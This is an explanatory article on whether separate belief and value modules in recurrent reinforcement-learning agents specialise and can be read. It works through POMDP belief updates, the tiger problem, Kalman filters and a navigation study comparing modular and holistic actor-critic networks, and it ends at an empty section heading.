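# Separate belief and value modules in reinforcement-learning agents: do they specialise, and can they be read?

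## Beliefs, values and memory in a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Often the agent sees only part of its surroundings. For example, a robot in a large office building may reach a junction that looks just like several others, and it can tell them apart only by remembering its route. Such an agent has to estimate what the hidden part of the world is probably like, and researchers call this estimate its belief. It also has to work out which action will bring the most reward given that belief. The long-run reward it can expect from an action is called the action's value.

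Some designers train a single neural network to handle both memory and the calculation of value. Others give each job to a separate module, hoping that the agent will learn better or that people will be able to read its belief from the memory module. Splitting the network guarantees neither result, because training usually adjusts the whole network to improve its final output and doesn't specify what the memory module should store.

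### States, rewards and values

At each time step the world is in some state, which fully describes whatever matters to the task. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

An action can affect rewards that arrive much later, so the agent needs a measure of long-term reward. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner. Value is the expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows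 its policy afterwards.

The agent does not know the true values and has to learn them from its own errors. Suppose it puts the value of its present situation and action at 5. It acts, receives no reward, and arrives somewhere that it values at 6. With γ = 0.9, the new evidence values the earlier situation at 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the old estimate was 0.4 too low. This gap is the temporal-difference error:

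δ = r + γ Q(next) − Q(now)

Training changes the network's weights a little at a time to shrink the gap, which averages zero once the estimates are right.

Many agents use two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q and learns from the temporal-difference error. The actor chooses actions and learns to choose those for which the critic's Q estimates are high. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained agents of this type in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, and they point out that only the actor interacts with the world after training. Both networks need an estimate of any hidden state, so such an agent can have two beliefs, which may differ.

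### How a belief changes with evidence

An agent that cannot see the state instead receives an observation, which depends on the state but may be noisy or incomplete. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes this problem with three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to s′. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

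A belief b gives every possible state s a probability b(s), in the light of all observations and actions so far. After a new action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is a prediction of the new state, based on the old belief and the likely effects of the action. Multiplying by O shifts the prediction towards states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

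Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the prediction with a row of four squares, of which the third is a goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that tries to move off the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the three ordinary squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth square rises to 0.74. Because the ordinary squares look alike, the agent can tell them apart only by using its own moves and the fact that it has not seen the goal.

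Their tiger problem isolates the effect of the correction. An agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The tiger is then placed behind a random door again. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1, and the sound comes from the correct side 85% of the time.

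The belief starts at 0.50 for each door. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters:

b(left) = (0.85 × 0.50) ÷ (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85

It listens again and hears the same side:

b(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second sound had come from the right, the same sum would have returned the belief to 0.50, because two equally reliable cues pointing in opposite directions cancel.

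The agent needs values to decide what to do with this number. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. The table gives the expected reward of each action for an agent with one step left.

| Sounds heard | b(left) | Open right door | Open left door | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 | −45 | −1 |
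| left | 0.85 | −6.5 | −83.5 | −1 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 | −96.7 | −1 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 | −45 | −1 |

The tiger is most likely on the left after one sound and after two, but the best action differs. An agent that stored only its best guess could not determine when to stop listening, so a belief has to include the degree of doubt.

The example also shows why belief and value seem separable. With two steps left instead of one, the best action at a belief of 0.97 is to listen again, because opening a door would move the tiger and the agent wouldn't know where it was for the last step. The belief is the same in both cases, but its value differs. In the formulas, the belief update uses T and O but not rewards or a discount factor, while the value calculation uses rewards but doesn't require the agent's history once the belief is given. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore divide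 the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action.

### What the agent has to remember

Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient for a purpose if the full data would add nothing useful for that purpose. The belief is a sufficient statistic for acting well, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) expresses this as an equation in which Q depends on the history only through the belief computed from it.

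The belief is sufficient but may not be necessary, and it is hard to maintain. An exact update requires the agent to know T and O, which a learning agent usually does not, and the computation becomes intractable in large or continuous worlds. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) add that a belief covers every state of the environment, including those irrelevant to the task. They also showed that a network can learn values without a full belief.

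*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives two conditions that a smaller summary must meet. The summary must be enough to predict how well an action will perform, and enough, together with the action, to predict the summary's next value. A belief meets both conditions, and for some problems, such as certain machine-repair models, something simpler does too.

An agent can also solve the tiger problem without computing probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues compute the best long-run policy and show that it reduces to a small diagram, in which the agent listens until one side is ahead by two sounds and then opens the other door. The agent can follow this diagram by keeping count. Anyone who knows how reliable the sounds are can convert the count into a belief. The probability that the tiger is on the side with more sounds is 0.85 when that side is one ahead and 0.97 when it is two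 ahead, and each side has a probability of 0.50 when the count is level. The count is therefore a belief-like representation, meaning activity that carries the information in a belief without being an explicit probability distribution.

An agent that applies Bayes' rule and one that follows the old diagram would act identically under the original conditions, but differently when conditions change. If the sounds become right only 65% of the time, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five. The agent applying Bayes' rule with the new reliability would do so, whereas the agent with the old diagram would open a door after a lead of two, when its true probability of being right is only about 0.78.

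### Networks with and without memory

A feed-forward network is memoryless, meaning its output depends only on its present input. In the tiger problem, a memoryless agent can never get past the second row of the table, because its latest sound supports a belief of at most 0.85. At that belief, opening a door loses 6.5 on average, and the alternative is to keep listening forever, losing reward each time. Designers can give the network its last few observations together, but the agent still loses anything older.

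A recurrent network carries part of its activity, its hidden state h, from one step to the next. Lambrechts and colleagues point out how closely its update matches that of a belief:

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Both f and u take the old summary, the last action and the new observation, and return a new summary. Bayes' rule fixes f, but training can settle on any u that serves the final objective. The resemblance makes it plausible that a recurrent network will learn something like a belief, but it is not evidence that any particular network has done so. *Reinforcement Learning* gives some reason for doubt, stating that recurrent policies typically do not plan to gather information because they have no explicit notion of uncertainty, although such behaviour can arise when an agent trains on many related tasks.

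Zhang and colleagues call a network holistic if a single recurrent module computes belief and value together, or belief and action together, and modular if each of these variables has its own module. Their modular critic is a recurrent module followed by a memoryless one, and its wiring enforces the division. Only the recurrent module can combine evidence over time, so the belief has to arise there, and only the memoryless module receives the action being evaluated, so the recurrent module cannot compute an accurate Q for it. They found no equally simple way to keep the choice of action out of the actor's recurrent module, since end-to-end training may spread that computation over both modules.

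### Three claims and the evidence for each

People who say that a network has separate belief and value modules may mean any of three things.

They may mean confinement, where only one part of the network can compute a certain variable. A designer can establish this from the wiring before training begins. For example, a module with no memory cannot integrate evidence over time, whatever its weights. Zhang and colleagues say that their diagrams show where a variable can be computed, not where the network encodes it. The recurrent module passes its belief to the value module, so an observer may well find the belief there too.

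Functional specialisation is the stronger claim that each part does a job the others do not. The wiring is not enough to show this. In a modular critic for the tiger problem, for example, the recurrent module could compute the whole row of action values (−1, +6.7 and −96.7), leaving the memoryless module only to pick the entry for the given action. The wiring would be exactly as designed, and the recurrent module would still have no access to the action, but almost all of the work on value would happen in the module meant for belief. Ruling this out requires measuring what each trained module contains, or damaging one module at a time and seeing which abilities suffer.

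The remaining claim is that people can interpret a module's internal state. This claim has versions of increasing strength, and evidence for one version does not carry over to the next.

The lowest grade of evidence is decoding, which recovers the belief from the network's activity. Hennig and colleagues fit a linear map W from the activity zₜ to the true belief bₜ by minimising the sum of ‖Wzₜ − bₜ‖² over time, then test the map on data not used in the fitting. A good fit shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it, and a tiger-counting agent would pass easily. A decoder that recovers the true state, such as the agent's location, tests whether the network's estimate is accurate, but not whether the network also represents the uncertainty in that estimate.

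*A known update rule.* At the middle grade, new evidence changes the state according to a known rule. In the tiger problem, conflicting sounds should return the state to its starting point, and less reliable sounds should move it less. For navigation, the natural comparison is the extended Kalman filter, which weights prediction and observation by their reliability. Hennig and colleagues likewise treat a network's dynamics as a separate test from decoding.

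The highest grade is *intervention*, in which an experimenter edits the agent's state and its behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. For example, suppose an agent has heard one sound from the left and is about to listen again. If the experimenter has correctly identified the activity that represents its belief, editing that activity to raise the belief from 0.85 to 0.97 should make the agent open the right-hand door. Returning the belief to 0.50 after a second sound should make it listen.

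Measurements of specialisation and readability also need a comparison with an undivided network trained on the same task. If a decoder recovers the belief equally well from the undivided network, its success with the modular one is not a reason to divide the network.

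## A navigation agent divided into belief and value modules

Zhang and colleagues trained both modular and holistic agents on a task from earlier experiments, in which macaques used a joystick to steer through a virtual world. The monkeys adapted immediately when experimenters changed the joystick's sensitivity, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the brain's division into specialised areas helps with this. They could test the idea with artificial agents because they could choose each agent's architecture.

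### Steering to a target that has disappeared

Each trial starts with the agent at the centre of a flat plane, facing forward. A target appears 100 to 400 cm away, up to 35° to the left or right, and disappears after 0.3 seconds. The agent has to drive to the target's location from memory and stop within 65 cm of its centre. Even an optimal agent needs about 2 seconds to reach the furthest targets, so it makes most of that journey with no target in view.

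The plane has no landmarks either. A monkey sees small triangles on the ground, and their drift across the screen (the optic flow) indicates how fast the monkey is moving and turning. Each triangle disappears after about a quarter of a second, so the monkey can't use the triangles to work out where it is. The artificial agents receive a few numbers instead of the picture.

The task is modelled as a POMDP with time steps of 0.1 seconds. The state is seven numbers: the agent's x and y position, its heading, its forward speed, its turning speed, and the target's x and y position. An action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for driving and one for turning. Pushing the joystick fully gives a forward speed of 200 cm/s or a turning speed of 90° per second, but random noise then changes the resulting movement. In the standard task, the noise has a standard deviation of 40 cm/s for forward speed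 and 18° per second for turning speed.

An observation consists of four numbers. Two are the agent's speed and turning speed, with further noise of 20 cm/s and 9° per second. The other two are the target's coordinates, which become zero once the target disappears. The agent also receives its last action, but never its position.

The agent therefore has two imperfect sources for estimating how far it has travelled: the speeds it commanded and the speeds it observed. The errors in both accumulate. Suppose the agent drives straight ahead for 2 seconds, or 20 steps. If it relied only on its commands, it would misjudge each step by about 4 cm, and its final error would have a standard deviation of 4 × √20 ≈ 18 cm. If it relied only on its observations, the standard deviation would be 2 × √20 ≈ 9 cm. Errors in turning add to these. An agent does best by combining the two sources. The next section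 covers how well each network learned to weight them.

Stopping inside the zone earns a reward of 10. A stop counts only after the agent has started moving, and the trial ends without reward after 3.4 seconds. To help early learning, the agent also gets a partial reward for stopping nearby, which is about 3.2 just outside the zone and 0.1 at 130 cm from the target. The discount factor is 0.97 per step, so a detour that turns 20 steps into 25 lowers the value of the full reward from 5.4 to 4.7.

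### Training with two critics

The training method is a recurrent version of TD3, short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. "Deterministic" means that the actor outputs one definite action instead of a set of probabilities. "Twin" refers to a second critic, with the same wiring as the first but different initial weights. A single critic tends to overestimate, because training steers the actor towards whatever actions the critic happens to rate too highly. TD3 therefore takes the lower of two estimates when it computes the number that both critics should have predicted:

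y = r + 0.97 × min(Q₁, Q₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates of value at the next step. They come from slow copies of the critics. At each update, the copies' weights move only 0.5% of the way towards the critics' current weights. Without the copies, every change to a critic would also change the target it was learning to match. "Delayed" means that the actor learns once for every two updates of the critics. It learns from the first critic only.

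TD3 normally learns from single steps drawn at random from past experience, but a recurrent network's hidden state depends on everything since the trial began. The researchers therefore stored whole trials, each with its mirror image, and trained on 16 at a time. This let an error late in a trial change how the network handled an observation near the start.

All the recurrent modules are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which use learned gates to control what they store and discard. Agents with plain recurrent networks usually failed to learn. The general approach of training recurrent agents was already well established. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) found that carefully implemented recurrent agents, many of them trained with TD3, outperformed more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

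The researchers trained each agent without observation noise until it succeeded in 20% of trials, then switched the noise on. Most agents then trained for another 10,000 trials, and some for 100,000. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to chance, so the researchers trained every type of agent with eight random seeds, which set the initial weights and all the random events in training. Zhang and colleagues warn in the guide to their data that the same seed gives different weights on a different computer, although they expect the averages to hold.

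They also saved each agent every 500 trials and, for each kind of test, used the saved version with the highest reward rate on that kind of test. They applied this rule to every architecture. Scores under unfamiliar conditions therefore come from each agent's best saved version, which may not be the one from the end of its training.

### How the wiring confines belief and value

With u for the recurrent module and g for the memoryless one, the two critics compute:

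Holistic: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ), Qₜ = weighted sum of hₜ

Modular: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), Qₜ = g(hₜ, aₜ)

The first confinement device is g's lack of memory. One second into a trial, the agent's inputs are two noisy speeds, its last action and two zeros where the target's position used to be. These inputs do not show where the target is or how far the agent has come, so g has to get that information through hₜ.

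The second device is that the current action aₜ enters the critic only through the memoryless module. Suppose the agent is inside the reward zone and would still be inside it one step later. If it stops now, it gets 10. If it drives on for one step and then stops, the value is 0.97 × 10 = 9.7. The critic has to output a different value for each action, but hₜ is the same in both cases because the recurrent module has not received the action, so only the memoryless module can produce the difference.

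The recurrent module receives the action one step later, as the "last action". This timing matches the formulas for belief and value. The value of an action depends on the action itself, whereas the belief update uses the action only afterwards, to predict where it has taken the agent.

The second device works because the critic has an input that the current belief doesn't need. The actor has no such input, because it receives the observation and the last action, both of which the belief requires, and the current action is its output. Its recurrent module therefore has all the information needed to choose the action, and could do so itself, leaving the memoryless module only to pass the choice on. The agent can track its own movement without the target's position, but sending that position only to the memoryless module wouldn't work, because the module would lose it when the target disappears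 after 0.3 seconds. Designers can also separate modules by giving each its own training signal, but Zhang and colleagues trained the whole actor towards a single objective.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor's most compact representation that still allows perfect decisions has two states, "accept" and "reject", so it contains the decision and nothing else about the part. A navigation agent's memory can't shrink that far, because later steps require the target's position, but it could also hold the chosen action.

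In *Inductive biases of neural networks for generalization in spatial navigation*, an early version of the paper, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2022) wrote that highly modular networks "largely separate" belief from action and value. They omitted "largely" from the 2024 abstract, although it is still accurate for the actor.

### Five critics and three actors

Comparing only the fully modular and fully holistic agents can't show which device matters, or whether any two modules would work as well, so the researchers built five critics.

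| Critic | First module | Second module | Modules with access to the current action | Confines belief? | Confines value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (holistic) | recurrent | none | the only one | no | no |
| 2 | recurrent | recurrent | both | no | no |
| 3 | recurrent | memoryless | both | yes | no |
| 4 | recurrent | recurrent | second only | no | yes |
| 5 (modular) | recurrent | memoryless | second only | yes | yes |

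There are only three actors, because a designer cannot vary an actor's access to the current action. Actor 1 is a single recurrent module, actor 2 has two recurrent modules in sequence, and actor 3 has a recurrent module followed by a memoryless one. The researchers trained all 15 combinations for 100,000 trials after the first phase.

Critics 3 and 5 are the most informative pair because they differ only in whether the first module receives the current action. Critics 2 and 4 provide the same test with two recurrent modules. The effect of confining belief is harder to isolate. Going from critic 4 to critic 5 removes the second module's memory, but it also replaces 128 LSTM units with two layers of 300 simpler units, so a difference in performance could come from either change. The results, covered in a later section, gave no sign that confining belief helps unless the critic also confines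 value.

### Equal numbers of weights

A larger network might do better just because of its size, so the researchers gave both kinds of network a similar number of trainable weights. The holistic networks have 220 LSTM units, while the modular ones have 128 LSTM units followed by two layers of 300 ordinary units. In *Neural network modularity*, a tutorial with code for the two actors, Zhang leaves the exact weight count as an exercise for students.

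An LSTM unit has four sets of weights. Each set contains one weight for every input and one for every LSTM unit in the module, plus two constants in PyTorch, the software the researchers used. A module with n inputs and H units therefore has 4H(n + H + 2) weights. The holistic critic's LSTM has eight inputs: the four observed numbers, two for the last action and two for the current action. The modular critic's LSTM has six, because the current action enters later.

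| Part | Holistic critic | Modular critic |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4 × 220 × (8 + 220 + 2) = 202,400 | 4 × 128 × (6 + 128 + 2) = 69,632 |
| First layer of 300 | none | (128 + 2 + 1) × 300 = 39,300 |
| Second layer of 300 | none | (300 + 1) × 300 = 90,300 |
| Output | 220 + 1 = 221 | 300 + 1 = 301 |
| Total | 202,621 | 199,533 |

The totals differ by about 1.5%. The same calculation gives 201,082 weights for the holistic actor and 199,234 for the modular one, so size alone is unlikely to explain a gap in performance.

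The holistic and modular networks also differ in memory and depth. Each LSTM unit carries two numbers from one step to the next, so the holistic network carries 440 numbers and the modular one 256. The modular network has two extra layers between its memory and its output, which its critic can use to compute the value. In the holistic critic, the same activity has to preserve evidence for later steps and represent the value in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If the modular critic performs better, the extra depth could be the reason, whether or not its modules have specialised. Critics 3 and 5 avoid this problem because they have the same memory and depth and differ by only about a thousand weights.

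### What the first module may still contain

Within the limits set by the wiring, the modular critic's recurrent module may contain more than a belief, or less.

The critic's recurrent module can, for instance, encode the value of the action that the actor is about to take. It receives the same observations and past actions as the actor, and the actor is deterministic, so in principle the module could predict the actor's next action and the reward that will follow. If a trained actor would stop inside the zone, the module could already encode the value of 10 before the critic receives that action.

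Training somewhat discourages reliance on this shortcut. To make the agent explore, the researchers added random noise to its actions, which range from −1 to 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 initially, then 0.5 and 0.4, so the critic had to evaluate many actions that the actor would not have chosen. After training, they switched the noise off, so the history determines every action. A linear decoder could therefore find accurate values in the "belief" module without contradicting the wiring diagram.

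As in the tiger problem, the recurrent module could also do most of the computation needed to value actions that the actor would never choose. The tiger problem has three actions and a joystick has infinitely many positions, but a few numbers may still be enough to describe the values of all those positions. If value is roughly a quadratic function of the two action components, six coefficients describe it. The recurrent module has 128 outputs, so it could supply all six. The memoryless module would then only have to insert the action and add up the terms.

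The recurrent module could also do too little. Only the accumulation of evidence has to happen there, although Zhang and colleagues write that an accurate belief can only be computed in that module. Suppose an agent drives straight ahead and its recurrent module keeps two running totals of the distance travelled, 300 cm according to its commands and 320 cm according to its observations. If the right weights are 0.2 for commands and 0.8 for observations, the best estimate is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 320 = 316 cm. The memoryless module could do this sum. The recurrent module would then store the evidence, and the estimate would first appear in the module meant for value.

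This is harder on a curved path, because the direction of each step depends on the heading at the time, so two totals are no longer enough. The LSTM could still pass on all its inputs uninterpreted, though training may never produce such a code. Over 20 steps the agent receives 40 velocity readings and 40 numbers describing its past actions. The target's position brings the total to 82 numbers, and the LSTM passes 128 to the next module.

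These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the recurrent module contains a finished estimate of position, a linear decoder should recover it, and unfamiliar noise should disturb the estimate as expected from how the module weights cues. If the module contains the value of the actor's next action, a value decoder should also work there.

### Which memory holds the agent's belief

During training, the actor and the two critics each have a separate memory, not counting those of the slow copies, and these memories may disagree. Suppose the actor's memory places the target 50 cm ahead and the first critic's places it 80 cm ahead. The agent should stop if the actor's estimate is right, because it is already inside the reward zone. But stopping would earn only the partial reward by the critic's estimate, so training pushes the actor to drive on. A mistaken belief in the critic can therefore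 affect the actor's behaviour even when the actor's own estimate is correct.

Only the actor operates after training, so editing a critic's memory at that point would not change the agent's path. The belief that guides behaviour is in the actor's memory, which is why Zhang and colleagues recorded from the actor when they tested how accurately the agents tracked their position in unfamiliar conditions. But the actor also has the weaker guarantee, so finding that the critic's modules had specialised would not establish that the actor's had too.

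Agents of this kind often have separate memories, for reasons that have little to do with readability. Ni and colleagues list 18 earlier recurrent designs, 11 of which gave the actor and critic separate memories. In their experiments, a shared memory made the training updates larger and hindered learning. *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) also reports better performance with separate memories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such interference to a conflict between the actor, which needs features that help it choose actions, and the critic, which needs features that predict returns.

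Garcin and colleagues measured how far actor and critic diverge when each has its own representation. One of their agents played Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Its actor's representation contained 23% more information than a shared one about which action had led from one moment to the next, while its critic's contained 48% less. The critic's representation contained 324% more information than the shared one for telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones, and the actor's contained 96% less. Both contained more information about value, by 41% in the critic's and 37% in the actor's, so separating the critic did not remove value information from the actor's representation.

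Those agents had no recurrent memory and learned by a different method. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for the navigation task, but they are still a reason to examine the actor's and the critic's memories separately.

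## What the navigation agents' memory learned to do

In the standard task, a navigation agent should rely more on the speed it observes than on the speed it commands, because the observed speed is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to do so from reward alone. They compared the agents with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and concluded that the modular agent had learned an update rule "akin to recursive Bayesian estimation". A recursive method computes each new estimate from the previous one and the latest evidence.

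### Prediction and update

A Kalman filter stores a belief as two things, a best estimate and a variance that measures the uncertainty in it. Each step has the same two parts as the belief update in the tiger problem. In the prediction step, the filter works out where the last action should have led and adjusts the variance to allow for noise in the movement. In the update step, it moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the observation. The Kalman gain K sets how far:

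K = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + observation variance)

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × predicted variance

Suppose an agent commands a speed of 100 cm/s and observes a speed of 150 cm/s. With a gain of 0.8, its new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 140 cm/s. With a gain of 0.2, it is 110 cm/s. The agent would ignore the command at a gain of 1 and the observation at a gain of 0.

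According to TU Berlin's *Nonlinear Extensions*, the Kalman filter is optimal if the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The navigation task isn't linear, because the effect of speed on the agent's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles this by treating the motion as linear near the current estimate. It uses this approximation only for the uncertainty, and puts the estimate itself through the exact equations of motion.

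The EKF in the navigation study estimates five numbers instead of the state's seven, because it tracks the agent's position relative to the target. A five-by-five covariance matrix replaces the single variance. It records the uncertainty in each number and how errors in different numbers are correlated. For example, if the agent's heading is uncertain, its sideways position becomes more uncertain as it drives. The uncertainty in all five numbers is close to zero at the start of each trial, because the agent can see the target and has not yet moved.

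### Why the right gain is constant

The gain usually depends on how certain the filter already was. Neuromatch, which runs online courses in computational neuroscience, gives code for the one-dimensional case, in which the predicted variance is

D² × previous variance + movement noise variance

where D is the factor by which the old state carries over into the new one. Take D = 1, a movement noise variance of 0.04 and an observation variance of 0.01. If the filter was certain of the old state, the gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. If the old variance was 0.36, the predicted variance is 0.40 and the gain rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.98. A filter of this kind has to keep track of its own uncertainty to weight the next observation correctly.

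In the navigation task, D is 0 for speed. The equations in Zhang's tutorial set each new speed to the joystick command times the maximum speed, plus fresh noise, with no term for the old speed. Uncertainty about the old speed therefore has no effect on the prediction of the new one, and only the two noise levels matter. The standard task has noise of 0.2 in prediction and 0.1 in observation, as fractions of the maximum speed:

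K = 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

Swapping the two noise levels makes the gain 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The gain for turning speed is the same because its noise levels are the same fractions of the maximum turning speed.

The filter corrects its speed estimates, which then determine the next predicted position. It never corrects position directly because the observation contains no information about position beyond what the speeds provide. Tracking position correctly in this task therefore requires only a single constant weight of 0.8.

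Getting this weight wrong has little effect on performance in the standard task. If an agent drives straight ahead for 20 steps, a gain of 0.8 leaves a distance error with a standard deviation of about 8 cm. A gain of 0.2 gives about 14 cm, relying on observations alone gives 9 cm, and relying on commands alone gives 18 cm. The reward zone has a radius of 65 cm, so an agent can weight its evidence badly and still stop inside it most of the time. All the agents learned to stop accurately in this task, but that is weak evidence about what their memories had learned.

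### Finding the weighting by adding noise

The researchers needed a test that would reveal a bad weighting of observations and commands in the agent's behaviour. An agent that relies on observations should do much worse when they become less reliable, and one that relies on its commands should do much worse when its movements become less predictable.

To see what each pattern would look like, Zhang and colleagues trained two reference agents whose actor and critics used an EKF instead of an LSTM. Memoryless networks learned to compute actions and values from the filter's estimate and covariance. The first agent trained with the standard noise and used a gain of 0.8, while the second trained with the noise levels swapped and used a gain of 0.2.

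After training, the researchers raised each of the two noise levels by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 of the maximum speed, giving 25 combinations. They ran 2,000 trials for each of the eight random seeds. The filters kept their old gains throughout, even though those gains were no longer the best.

For a gain of K, the error in the speed estimate should have a variance of (1 − K)² times the prediction variance plus K² times the observation variance. The table gives the resulting standard deviation at the four corners of the grid.

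| Added prediction noise | Added observation noise | Speed error with gain 0.8 | Speed error with gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 cm/s | 18 cm/s |
| 0.8 | 0 | 43 cm/s | 144 cm/s |
| 0 | 0.8 | 144 cm/s | 43 cm/s |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 149 cm/s | 149 cm/s |

To measure how accurately the agents stopped, the researchers calculated the share of trials that would have earned a reward with smaller or larger reward zones. They compared this with the share after shuffling the targets between trials. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 0.5 if stops are unrelated to the target and close to 1 if they are accurate. Each agent's pattern of failure is its drop in AUC from the training condition to each of the 25 conditions. As expected, extra observation noise hurt the first reference agent more, and extra prediction noise hurt the second more.

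### Which agents matched which filter

The researchers then ran the same test on four kinds of agent with LSTMs, one for each combination of a modular or holistic actor with a modular or holistic critic. All had trained with the standard noise. For each kind, the researchers correlated its 25 drops in accuracy with those of the two reference agents.

The fully modular agent most closely matched the filter with a gain of 0.8. Agents with holistic critics, even those with modular actors, were more like the filter with a gain of 0.2, so they seemed to rely more on the less reliable source. Giving the actor a separate recurrent module was therefore not enough for it to learn the right weighting.

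The critic can have this effect because it trains the actor. Zhang and colleagues found that the temporal-difference errors of modular critics fell faster during training and ended up much lower. They suggest that a critic that estimates value poorly gives the actor a poor training signal, so the actor learns worse beliefs and worse actions.

The modular agents' preference for observations came from training. To test whether such agents favour observations whatever the noise, the researchers trained modular agents with the two noise levels swapped, and those agents resembled the filter with a gain of 0.2.

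Another possibility is that the agents differed in how well they steered, not in how they estimated their position. Extra prediction noise also pushes the agent off course, so accuracy can fall even if the agent knows exactly where it is. The critic affects steering too. An agent with a holistic critic and an EKF in its actor took less efficient paths than the modular agent and earned rewards at a lower rate, even though it had the filter's belief.

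But steering skill is probably not the whole explanation. The holistic agent outperformed the modular one when the researchers made observations much less reliable than predictions. That result would be expected if the holistic agent relied more on its own commands, but not if it were just less skilful in general.

### Sixteen combinations of training noise

The researchers trained modular and holistic agents with every combination of four levels of prediction noise and four levels of observation noise, from 0 to 0.3 times the maximum speed. They did this because a single pair of noise levels and its reverse might have suited the modular agent by chance. Each combination has its own ideal gain, given by the same formula.

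| Prediction noise | Observation noise 0 | Observation noise 0.1 | Observation noise 0.2 | Observation noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

With no noise at all, prediction and observation agree exactly and any gain works equally well.

The researchers ran each trained agent through the five-by-five test and compared its pattern of failures with those of the two original reference agents. The modular agents adapted to the noise they were trained with, relying more on observations or predictions, whichever were more reliable. The holistic agents did this less well, and in some conditions they relied more on predictions even though observations were more reliable.

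This is better evidence than the first comparison, because the same architecture produced different weightings when the evidence warranted them. It still doesn't give a number for each agent's gain. Zhang and colleagues refer to the "learned Kalman gain", but they report the correlation with each reference agent instead.

A rough calculation shows how much that correlation can hide. Suppose an agent's loss of accuracy were proportional to the squared error in its speed estimate. An agent trained with the standard noise would then have these correlations with the two reference agents across the 25 conditions.

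| Agent's gain | Correlation with the 0.8 filter | Correlation with the 0.2 filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.999 |

Real scores don't follow squared error exactly, because AUC levels off once an agent is stopping almost at random. Still, the table suggests that the test can distinguish an agent that relies mainly on observations from one that relies mainly on predictions. But it seems barely able to distinguish a gain of 0.8 from a gain of 1.0, so an agent that ignored its own commands would pass as a good Kalman filter.

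This matters because an agent could seem to follow the training noise without combining the two sources. It could simply pick the more reliable one, with a gain of 1 when observations were more reliable and 0 when predictions were. Training in the standard task gives an agent little reason to combine them, since relying on observations alone increases the error over a 20-step drive only from 8 cm to 9 cm. Zhang and colleagues have published their trained agents and stored test results, which could help settle whether the agents combine the sources, because other researchers could compare each agent with filters covering the whole range of gains.

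### Ten times more training

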